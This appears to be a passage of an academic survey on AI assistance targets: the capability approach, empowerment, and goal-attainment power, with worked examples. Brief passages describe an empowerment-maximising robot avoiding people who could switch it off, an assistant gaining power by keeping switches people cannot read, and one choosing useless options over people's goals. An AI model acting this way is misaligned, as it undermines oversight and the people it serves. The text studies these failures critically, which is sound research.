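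Weighing the capabilities is just as hard. Sen conceded in 1979 that combining them into an index is a serious problem and that the weights must depend on a society's conventions. Nussbaum avoids weights by forbidding trade-offs. But suppose getting around and studying both have thresholds, and nobody can provide the extra $25 for Ines. Nussbaum's theory implies that her government has failed her, which may be right, but it doesn't help an assistant decide which of the two to secure first.

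A weighted sum would not work either, because capabilities depend on each other: without food, the rest are worth very little. Some economists would weight each capability by how much it adds to people's satisfaction with life, but then satisfaction seems to be the real aim. A less ambitious answer is to rank two capability sets only when one is better in every respect that counts. This leaves many pairs unranked, and a later section covers formal attempts to do better.

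### London and Heidari's model of beneficial AI

London and Heidari use both a list of central capabilities and the person's own values. A function *r* rates how much access to each central capability a given *b* provides, and a vector θ sets the thresholds. *Q*\* is the part of *Q* that meets every threshold. If the thresholds require both getting around and studying, Paul's *Q*\* contains only (1, 1) and Ines's is empty.

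A second function, *v*, scores each *b* on each of the person's life goals, according to their informed and considered values. London and Heidari distinguish *v* from *u*, the person's everyday preferences, which may reflect a passing urge. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. *M* is the set of lives in *Q* for which *Q* contains no better life. If Ines cares about both company and learning, *M* contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), since neither is better than the other.

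The model has two necessary conditions for an AI system's effect on someone to be morally permissible. Primes mark the sets after the interaction.

1. It must not empty *Q*\*. A person who could meet every threshold before must still be able to.
2. For every *b* in *M*, there must be some *b*′ in *Q*′ that scores at least as high on every goal.

The second condition forbids an assistant from taking away Ines's taxis and leaving her only the course, even if the assistant thinks the course is better for her. But in this model, not all choice is valuable in itself. In the hall with four doors, if a person's considered values put the room behind C above the room behind B in every respect, an assistant could seal B without breaking either condition, provided the person still meets the thresholds.

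London and Heidari set a higher standard for assistance than for permissibility. A smart speaker that plays music on request adds something to *Q*, but for most people this is only a weak benefit. Either of two conditions is sufficient for a meaningful one:

1. The system improves *Q*\*: no option in it gives way to anything worse as measured by *r*, and at least one gives way to something better.
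2. The system improves *M* in the same sense, as measured by *v*.

Rescue planning after an earthquake can satisfy the first condition, and software that helps someone run the small business they care about can satisfy the second. Taken literally, the first condition requires an improvement on some option already in *Q*\*. Ines's *Q*\* is empty, so fitting ramps to the buses would not count. London and Heidari clearly want it to count, since they say that the most significant benefits lift people over a threshold. The obvious fix is to add that turning an empty *Q*\* into a non-empty one is always an improvement.

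A benefit can also be impermissible. A treatment might improve a pianist's health but stop them from playing, which could satisfy the first sufficient condition while violating the second necessary one.

London and Heidari then use the model to define several ways of wronging people. They begin with an intervention that is not wrong. Someone who wants the uptown train is deep in conversation and steps onto the downtown one, and a friend pulls them off. This is **paternalism**, because the friend overrides a choice for the chooser's own good. It is justified if:

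- the friend knows what the person would choose on their own considered values;
- the person is missing a fact that would change their choice;
- there is no way to tell them in time;
- the intervention does not burden them more than the risk it averts.

If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. London and Heidari want AI systems to avoid paternalism wherever possible, because a helper's estimate of someone's values is often wrong. The cases they accept are mostly ones people arrange for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending emails when drunk.

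Suppose a man installs a monitoring system in his mother's home. He puts her safety first, but she puts her privacy first, so this is unjustified paternalism. If she agrees only because he threatens to stop helping her, it is also **coercion**, which means restricting someone's options by force or threat without a right to do so. If he hides how much the system records, it is **deception**, which means steering someone's choice by shaping the information available to them.

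**Exploitation** steers people for someone else's material gain, as when a website's design nudges customers into purchases they would not make on reflection. It need not involve threats or lies. London and Heidari count an unfair deal as a wrong even when the person accepts it freely and with full information. They follow Nussbaum in holding that affiliation includes being treated as an equal, so an unfair deal pushes the person below the threshold for affiliation and violates the first necessary condition.

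**Domination** is the general case, in which one party has enough power over another person's information or circumstances to get them to make the choice that party wants, whatever the person values. The aim need not be money. In London and Heidari's example, someone who controls what a social media platform shows its users uses that control to build support for a political movement.

London and Heidari want their model to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary. It is precise enough that programmers might try to build it in as a checklist, but London and Heidari say in a note that automating compliance is not its intended use and that they expect both ethical and technical obstacles. The main obstacle is that nobody can observe *v* directly, so an assistant that checked its own actions against the second necessary condition would be relying on its own guess about what the person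 values.

### Capabilities as a target for AI

More recent work puts less weight on formal conditions. Ratti and Graves would judge an AI tool by whether it expands or restricts Nussbaum's central capabilities, and they use conversion factors to decide. A bicycle expands a person's capabilities in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but hardly at all in a desert. Similarly, a tutoring program can bring lessons to a remote village only if the pupils have an internet connection and time to use it.

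They also note that technology can change what people take a capability to be. Social media, for example, has changed ideas about friendship, and so about affiliation. This makes it hard to use capabilities as a fixed standard, because a widely used assistant could change the standard by which people judge it.

*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) uses the capability approach to distinguish two easily confused jobs. The first is to ask whether a system's tasks and goals fit a moral commitment, which requires little knowledge of how the system works. The second is to design its data, training and model to reflect that commitment. London and Heidari's model can already be used for the first job, and their warning is about rushing the second.

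Gabriel discusses capabilities under the heading of interests, or what is objectively good for a person. He thinks this target has considerable advantages. People disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want. An AI system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm others. But Gabriel considers the target incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal. It also needs principles for weighing one person's interests against another's, and for deciding whether future people and animals count.

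How far an assistant protects people from self-harm depends on whether it promotes functionings or capabilities. An assistant that promoted nutrition would try to stop a fast, whereas one that protected the capability to be nourished would make sure food was available and let the person decide whether to eat. A capability target therefore lacks some of the protection that Gabriel attributes to an interest-based target.

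### Objections and replies

Sen and Nussbaum both answer the charge of **paternalism** mainly by saying that people get opportunities they don't have to use. This answer has limits. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot choose whether to be healthy, so others have to promote the functioning itself. Some adults also want a life that falls below a threshold. London and Heidari would not force time off on someone who finds fulfilment in long working hours, but think a society can reasonably act to stop people climbing steep mountains without safety gear if the conditions for justified paternalism hold.

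Providing options can also be paternalistic without forcing anyone to do anything, because it uses resources people might prefer to spend differently. Suppose Ines has no wish to go out and would rather spend the extra $25 on a second course. An assistant that pays for taxis she will not use puts its own view of what she should be able to do above hers. A target based on a list of capabilities can avoid this only by letting people exchange those capabilities for other things, which Nussbaum's thresholds are partly meant to prevent.

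Resources may be a better measure than capabilities. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge argues that Sen and Nussbaum exaggerate how far they differ from Rawls. The real disagreement is whether a public standard of justice should take account of how well each person's body and mind convert resources into functionings. A defender of resources can still object to buses without ramps by arguing that public services should not suit only the average body. But it is hard to tell whether a service meets that standard without asking what different people can do with it, which means asking about their capabilities.

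Kelleher (2013) argues in *Capabilities versus Resources* that Pogge's disagreement with the capability approach is about what justice requires as well as how to measure disadvantage. Pogge accepts that disabled people are at a disadvantage and that others may have strong duties of humanity to help them. But he doubts that every such disadvantage is an injustice, because duties of justice are enforceable and impose burdens on others. Kelleher thinks justice can require society to remedy some shortfalls in capability, but that advocates of the approach must first show that the burdens are reasonable. This objection matters more for governments than for an assistant helping a willing user, since the assistant doesn't force anyone else to contribute. It becomes relevant to an assistant that has to divide scarce help among several people.

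Welfarists make the opposite complaint, that capabilities are themselves only means. Kelleher quotes the economist Louis Kaplow, who argues that a capability is only the ability to reach a worthwhile end. If so, Sen has repeated the mistake he found in Rawls. The philosopher Richard Arneson presents a related dilemma about how to rank capability sets. If the ranking follows each person's own preferences, the approach amounts to giving people opportunities for welfare, and if it doesn't, the approach imposes an account of the good life on them.

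Elizabeth Anderson, in *Justifying the Capability Approach to Justice*, replies that a standard of justice has to be public, and that only an objective measure such as capability can meet this demand. That is a good reason for a government to prefer capabilities, but a weaker one for a personal assistant that can ask its user. London and Heidari in effect accept both halves of the dilemma, using an objective list up to the thresholds and the person's considered values above them. Above the thresholds, then, their target is close to serving informed preferences, except that the person does the choosing.

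The last difficulty is that capabilities are hard to **observe**. If Paul and Ines both stay at home all week, their behaviour is the same even if one of them could have gone out and studied. Some capabilities also depend on what other people do. Each parent of a small child may be able to take a demanding job only if the other does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, functionings are almost always easier to measure than capabilities.

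Utilitarians have a similar problem. Sen pointed out in 1979 that marginal utility is also counterfactual, because it is how much a person would gain from one more unit of income. An assistant can often observe conversion factors even when it can't observe the options themselves. For example, it can check whether the buses have ramps without waiting for Ines to try one, though this only works for obstacles that someone has thought to look for. In a simulated world, the designers know *f*, *s* and *c* exactly, so a program can list everything within a person's reach, whether or not they choose it.

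## Empowerment as control over the future

Empowerment measures how much an agent can bring about, without ranking the outcomes. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it as a single measure that any animal or robot could use to tell good situations from bad ones. Sugar is good for a bacterium, high status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they argued that each gives the agent more options. Othello players had already found that a player with more available moves tends to do better.

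### The definition and some worked values

Simply counting the available actions would be misleading, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of *n* actions, *A*ⁿ, and its sensors show some reading, *S*, *n* steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

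𝔈 = max over *p*(*a*ⁿ) of *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ).

Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing action sequences, so it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. In this basic version, the agent commits to the whole sequence at the start. Only effects that the agent can perceive count. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe the neuron firing. Work on assistants usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world.

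When each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment depends only on *k*, the number of results the agent can reach. Mutual information is *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*), and the second term is zero because the actions determine the result. The first term is largest when all *k* results are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each result and choosing among them with equal probability, so 𝔈 = log₂ *k*. A survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment* (2013), gives the example of a 10 by 10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

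Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose doors B and C are open in the hall from the first section, but one attempt in ten ends in the wrong room. Choosing evenly between the doors is still best, so *H*(*S*) = 1. If we know which door the person tried, the remaining uncertainty about the room is that of a 90–10 split, or 0.47 bits. Empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits, so someone who reaches the intended room nine times out of ten has little more than half the empowerment of someone who never misses. If a failed attempt leaves the person stuck in the hall instead, and we count that as a third outcome, empowerment is 0.9 bits. It is higher at the same success rate because a failure can no longer be mistaken for a successful attempt at the other door.

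If both doors always led to the wrong room, empowerment would be 1 bit, because a person who knew about the swap could get either room by choosing the opposite door. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes **objective empowerment**, which uses the true effects of actions, from **subjective empowerment**, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. Someone who wrongly believes that B is locked has 1 bit of objective empowerment and no subjective empowerment. An assistant could raise their subjective empowerment just by telling them that B is unlocked.

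### Computing it, and what each shortcut gives up

The standard method for noisy cases is the **Blahut–Arimoto algorithm**, which improves a distribution over actions step by step:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, measure how much its results differ from the average over all actions: *d*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power *d*(*a*), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
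4. Recalculate *d*(*a*) and repeat until its average over the actions settles. That average is the empowerment.

In the hall with B, C and D open, picking the doors evenly gave only 0.92 bits because C and D lead to the same room. With even picking, *d* is log₂ 3 for B and log₂ 1.5 for each of C and D. Multiplying and rescaling gives ½ for B and ¼ each for C and D. These are the probabilities that gave 1 bit, so one round is enough here.

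The method needs the probability of every result of every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions to choose from, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states that "true empowerment often remains an ideal to be approximated in practice".

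One shortcut for computing empowerment is to extend only the few action sequences that add most to it, but this can miss options that open up later on a discarded path. Another, for robots with continuous movements, is to assume that the world responds linearly to each action, with added Gaussian noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method. It is fast but can be inaccurate near a wall or a cliff, where a small extra movement has a very different effect.

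Du and colleagues take a cruder approach in AvE, simulating many random action sequences and measuring how varied the end states are. This keeps *H*(*S*) but drops *H*(*S* | *A*), so it can count chance as control. Suppose a revolving door sends a person into one of two rooms at random. The end states are as varied as with two ordinary doors, but the person's empowerment is zero.

**Variational** methods train a second model, *q*, to guess the action from its result. For any given distribution over actions,

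*I*(*A*; *S*) ≥ *H*(*A*) + E[log₂ *q*(*a* | *s*)].

In the slippery hall, a model that correctly assigns 90% probability to the door matching the room recovers the full 0.53 bits, while a model that assigns it 80% gives an estimate of 0.48 bits. An inaccurate model therefore makes people look less powerful than they are. The method also still has to search for the best distribution over actions.

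**Contrastive** methods train a model to distinguish real pairs of an action and a later state from mismatched ones. The better an action predicts what follows, the easier this task is. These methods can learn from recorded behaviour in complicated environments, without a simulator. But the recordings only show what people did, so an estimate based on them measures empowerment under that behaviour rather than the maximum in the definition.

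### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes that concession into a new target, effective empowerment:

ℰ = E[Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)].

Here *a*ₜ is the person's action at time *t*, and *s*⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, with distant states less likely to be drawn. The actions come from the person's actual policy, and the assistant follows its own policy. The sum rewards the assistant both for helping now and for leading the person to situations where their choices will make a difference later.

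One reason for the change is that an assistant can collect data on how people behave, but not on the behaviour that would maximise their influence, which they may never have tried. The other is that measuring actual behaviour focuses help on places people go, whereas an assistant maximising ordinary empowerment might clear a path to a cupboard nobody uses.

The drawback is that unused options stop counting. If B and C are both open and someone always chooses C, their effective empowerment is zero, and an assistant could seal B without lowering it. The food that Sen's fasting person could have eaten would not count either. If 80% of the people who use the hall want C and 20% want B, effective empowerment is 0.72 bits, but it is still highest when people behave unpredictably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities,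 because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between empowerment and people's goals. For people who follow the Boltzmann model, effective empowerment over a long enough horizon sets a lower bound on the square of the average reward they achieve. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. This is a strong assumption, because real people care about few of the differences between states.

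### From a robot's own drive to a target for assistants

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate the robot itself. Maximizing empowerment can make a simulated robot balance a pole without anyone specifying balance as the goal, because an upright pole can still be tipped in either direction. Such a robot moves to the state with the highest empowerment, but it does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the maximum in empowerment's definition. It might stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it would not jump if that left it stuck at the bottom.

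Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to the people around a robot. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani point out that robots cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", and that even human lawyers argue about it. They propose three quantities instead:

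- The **human's empowerment** runs from the person's actions to the person's sensors. Keeping it high stands in for not harming them.
- **Transfer empowerment** runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It keeps the robot where the person can influence it, and stands in for obedience.
- The **robot's empowerment** runs from its actions to its own sensors and stands in for self-preservation.

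In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot maximising that empowerment would shield the person, but only when they are close enough to walk past. It would also avoid standing right beside them, where it would be in the way.

The substitutes for the other two laws are less convincing. If a robot always turns left when someone says "right", its movements carry as much information about the command as they would if it obeyed. A robot whose safety system switches it off near people has zero empowerment there, so it has a reason to keep away from them if it tries to preserve its empowerment. A computer-controlled companion in a video game similarly avoided standing where the player could shoot it, until its designers had it assume that the player meant well. Salge and Polani offer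 the quantities as rules of thumb, secondary to a robot's main task, and not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, dropped the robot's own empowerment altogether. They trained an assistant to widen the choices of another agent, the "leader", without being told the leader's goal. Their reasoning is that being able to reach many states helps with most goals. They tried three measures of choice:

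- **discrete choice**, the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps;
- **entropic choice**, the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps;
- **immediate choice**, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Unlike ordinary empowerment, these measures can be estimated by watching the leader, without a simulator. Entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and their results when the world is deterministic and the actions follow the leader's own policy. The calculation must hold the assistant's actions fixed, or the assistant could raise the score by moving around more.

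In one test, a leader can reach an apple only through a door that stays open while the assistant stands on a switch. Across three kinds of environment, the assistants did about as well as ones trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also found cases where maximising the leader's choice led to worse behaviour. An assistant that serves one leader also has no reason to protect anyone else's choices. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem, which a later section discusses.

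### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

Assistants that write long blocks of code often include wrong assumptions about what the programmer wants, which the programmer then has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes Empower, a training method meant to produce an assistant that writes only the predictable part of the code and then stops.

Training requires nothing but finished programs. The method cuts each program at a random point and looks at what the author wrote next. A language model that has not seen the programming problem then estimates how likely that text was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which

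−log₂ *p*(continuation | program so far) < η,

which means that the continuation has a probability above 2^(−η). In the simulated tests η was 0.32, so the probability had to be above about 80%. Suppose the next four tokens, which are words or parts of words, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9, and the fifth has 0.5. The first four together have a probability of 0.83 and all five have 0.41, so the assistant learns to stop after the fourth.

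Eighteen people tried the method in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
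| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants therefore saw 38% fewer suggestions from Empower than from the untrained model and accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The rates imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so Empower's advantage was that it interrupted people less and left them less to undo. The published results do not show whether anyone solved the problems faster.

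In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then writing up to ten tokens of its own. Empower had the highest success rate in all six pairings of three assistant models with two simulated programmers. The paper's headline result is an average increase of 192% over a model trained to imitate fixed lengths of code, but only one pairing matches that figure, with a rise from 9.7% to 28.2%. The other five showed gains of 31% to 151% over the same baseline. Against the best alternative in each pairing, the smallest gain was 10%, which is within the margin of error. None of the comparisons included a programmer working alone.

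### How closely the rule tracks empowerment

The paper connects the rule to effective empowerment by looking only at the programmer's next token and its influence on the future text:

*I*(next token; future text) ≤ *H*(next token).

It then estimates the entropy from a single token, using a language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's. If the programmer's next token is almost certain, it can carry almost no information about what follows, so the programmer loses little influence by leaving it to the assistant. This part of the argument is sound if the model predicts the programmer well.

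The reverse does not follow, because an unpredictable token need not be important. Whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does. The exact measure has the same problem. If the future text includes the token itself, as a program does unless someone deletes it, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the variable's name counts as influence. Predictable choices can also matter a great deal. Most programmers might make a program delete the original file after copying it, but a programmer who wanted to keep the original would want to be asked first.

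The rule also adds up uncertainty over the whole continuation, so it does not specifically detect decisions. With η at 0.32, it stops after 22 tokens even if each is 99% predictable. The user study used an η of 4, after pilot participants tended to prefer that value. This allows any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16, so the assistant can make three 50/50 choices in a row before stopping. The study is good evidence that programmers like shorter, more confident suggestions, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a target, since a designer who just wanted the assistant to stop when unsure could have chosen the same rule.

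### Horizon and description

Empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks. With a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a small cell can score the same as one in an open field, as long as no wall is directly beside it. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 10-by-10 maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer any square. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do anything have no use for a measure of what they can do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that the measure does not account for anything beyond its horizon. The choice of horizon can therefore reverse an assistant's advice, since a three-year degree leaves a student with fewer options this month but more in five years.

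The figures also depend on which features of the world count. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe an agent that can push a box. If its sensors register the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can push it to different places. If they don't, empowerment is the same everywhere, although the agent can still move the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to specify which parts of the state an agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that the result depends on the resolution. Someone who can walk to any point in a 10-metre corridor has 3.3 bits of empowerment if we divide it into metres and 10 bits if we divide it into centimetres.

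Designers can use this freedom to make the measure more sensible, for instance by distinguishing between rooms but not between positions within a room. But then they are deciding which differences matter to people, and empowerment was appealing because it was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Influence over things that don't matter

Klyubin and colleagues recognised in 2005 that empowerment does not measure how useful an agent's options are. An animal gains empowerment if it can produce a flash of light and see it, even if the flash serves no purpose. This may be harmless for an animal, but an assistant can trade useful options for useless ones.

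Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that maximising a person's empowerment can leave them unable to reach any of their goals. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant can make one of two interfaces work. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps. Together with never reaching one, that makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person cannot reach any of the four goals. Adding switches or steps can make the gap in empowerment arbitrarily large.

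## Power as the range of attainable goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment but brings none of their goals within reach. Heitzig and Potham propose counting attainable goals instead. Their measure, goal-attainment power, rises with the number of possible goals a person could attain and with how reliably they could attain each one. An assistant would raise this power for everyone it affects, but would not push it to the maximum. Heitzig and Potham set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and tried it in a small simulation. The 2026 version derives more of the formulas from axioms, so readers who object to one of those formulas can examine the axiom behind it.

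### One person's power

A goal is a set of states, for example all those in which the person is in the room behind door B. From its list of possible goals and its model of how someone with each goal would act, the assistant calculates *C*, the attainability of each goal *g*:

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if state *s* already satisfies *g*, and otherwise γₕ E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)].

The discount factor γₕ is below 1, and *C* is 0 if events end without the goal being attained. *C* is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γₕ = 0.9, if a person wants to reach the room behind B, its attainability is 0.9 when the door is open and 0.81 when the assistant has to open it first. If the person wrongly believes that B is locked and would never try it, the attainability is 0 even when the door is open.

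This formula is based on six axioms. Attainability must depend only on how likely the possible courses of events are. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and 1 only once they have attained it. Until then, it must depend only on what the attainability might be at the next step, rise whenever that next-step attainability rises, and satisfy a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, because the axioms allow the assistant to transform the numbers before and after averaging them. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest one, a plain average multiplied by γₕ, and call this a pragmatic choice.

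The person's power *I* combines all the goals on the list:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ.

Here the axioms restrict the formula more. Under the first four, no goal counts for more than another, power rises with the attainability of each goal, goals equally attainable in two situations cannot affect which situation gives more power, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together they imply a sum with one term per goal. The fifth, reliability preference, requires power to rise when attainability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Under the sixth, delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. These two make each term *C* raised to an exponent ζ, with ζ above 1. The last axiom requires power over two unrelated parts of life to add up. The logarithm ensures this because the chance of attaining a goal in both parts is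 the product of two separate chances, and logarithms turn products into sums.

The axioms do not fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Leaving discounting aside, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has

log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit,

and someone who can attain any of four goals with a probability of 50% has

log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

The second person might be choosing between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of prizes. If ζ were 1, both people would have 1 bit of power. In the hall where one attempt in ten ends in the wrong room, the sum is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so power is 0.70 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment.

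Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly from symmetry. A person who can choose freely among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance picks the outcome and the person has no influence, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which equals −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2. But this calculation leaves out any goal that the person's present state already satisfies. Elsewhere they require the list of goals to include such a goal, and its term of 1 prevents individual power from being negative.

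The preference for reliability also has a drawback. With ζ = 2, raising the attainability of a goal from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. An assistant would therefore tend to make a person's easy goals easier before it turned to the hard ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Nussbaum's thresholds require.

### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

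A target for one person is not enough, because raising one person's empowerment can reduce another's, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, found. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers as follows:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*).

Some of the axioms repeat those for goals: nobody's identity matters, everyone's power counts, and people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect the comparison. Under another axiom, adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, which focuses the measure on people with little power. The exponential form then follows from delay invariance and either of two further axioms: that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who was equally powerful.

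Designers have to choose the parameter ξ, which determines how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Each contributes 2⁻² = ¼ to the sum, which comes to 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term rises to 1. The other three terms shrink as those people gain power but never reach zero, so the sum stays above 1 and *P* is lower than before. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can offset the loss of one person's last bit when there are up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each.

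They defend such strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights, but the protection is weaker than a right. With four others, the sum starts at 1.25, and the assistant could take a person's last bit if each of the four rose above 2 bits. It could also take that bit to benefit one other person who started with no choice, if that person rose above 1 bit. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, which protects the last bit against gains to only one other person. At that setting, the assistant may take one of somebody's 20 options if someone else with 20 gets two more, or someone with 40 gets five more.

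The last quantity, *L*, combines *P* over present and future steps and over the ways events might go:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ].

Here γᵣ is the assistant's own discount factor. The axioms for time resemble those for people, except that order matters and earlier power counts for more. They allow formulas that ignore, favour or penalise unevenness over time. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise it by making η positive. The axioms for uncertainty leave the same three options, and they again choose the cautious one by making ρ positive. Both choices are value judgements that the axioms do not settle. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, 2 bits at each of two steps give a sum of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, while 1 bit and then 3 bits give ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. A lower sum is better, so steady power is preferred. For the same reason, 2 bits for certain are better than an even chance of 1 bit or 3.

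### Raising power gently

The assistant also follows the Boltzmann model, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the long-term power it expects after that action. An action expected to yield one more bit of power than another is twice as likely to be chosen if β = 1 and 32 times as likely if β = 5. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the world model will contain errors and the measure will miss some aspects of power, which an assistant that maximised *L* without restraint might drive to terrible levels. They also mention using *L* as a constraint, so that an assistant could serve its user's preferences as long as it did not reduce people's long-term power.

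An assistant that expects to choose partly at random may plan more cautiously, but its random choices can themselves do harm. In an example from 2025, an assistant opens a series of boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Only the assistant can read the labels on most switches. It hands over the switches that the person can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. It thus gains more power than the person without aiming to. If some switches would destroy the world, an assistant with a finite β might press one by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant should plan as if it will make many mistakes later, so that it stops opening boxes sooner, but use a higher β when it acts, so that it makes fewer.

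### Predicted behaviour

An assistant maximising empowerment would offer people as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's would stop at some point, because people choose less reliably from long menus. If each of *k* options satisfies a different goal and people follow the Boltzmann model with parameter βₕ, the best menu has about

*k* = (e^βₕ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. Heitzig and Potham suggest that βₕ lies between 3 and 7, which corresponds to error rates between about 5% and 0.1%. With ζ = 2, the formula then recommends anything from 19 options to nearly 1,100. Even the shorter menu is hard to call considerate. At βₕ = 3, someone choosing from 19 options gets the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 69% for a menu of ten. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.40 bits to 2.25.

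Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants task A or task B, and says the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant acts once it has heard the same command *k* times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. With γₕ = 0.99, each task has an attainability of 0.891 for *k* = 1, 0.964 for *k* = 2 and 0.958 for *k* = 3. Because *k* = 2 gives the highest attainability, the assistant asks for the command once and for confirmation once. In the 2025 version of the model, the best policy at the same error rate was to ask for confirmation twice, because that version did not count the delay in the first round. Both versions assume that errors are independent, so they don't cover a person who has misunderstood what task A involves and confirms it every time.

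The assistant would also make **binding commitments**. Suppose it can do either task A or task B, and can offer the person two buttons to choose between them. If it does A immediately, the person can attain one goal for certain, so their power is 0 bits. If it offers the buttons without labels, the person has to guess, so each task has an attainability of ½ and power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a perfectly rational person can attain either task, so power is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with a single, perfectly rational person, an assistant never does worse by committing in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway.

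They also expect it to follow social norms, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. Where people expect each other to drive on the right, an assistant that drove on the left would cause collisions, which reduce people's power. The assistant would therefore drive on the right even if no one had told it to value the rule.

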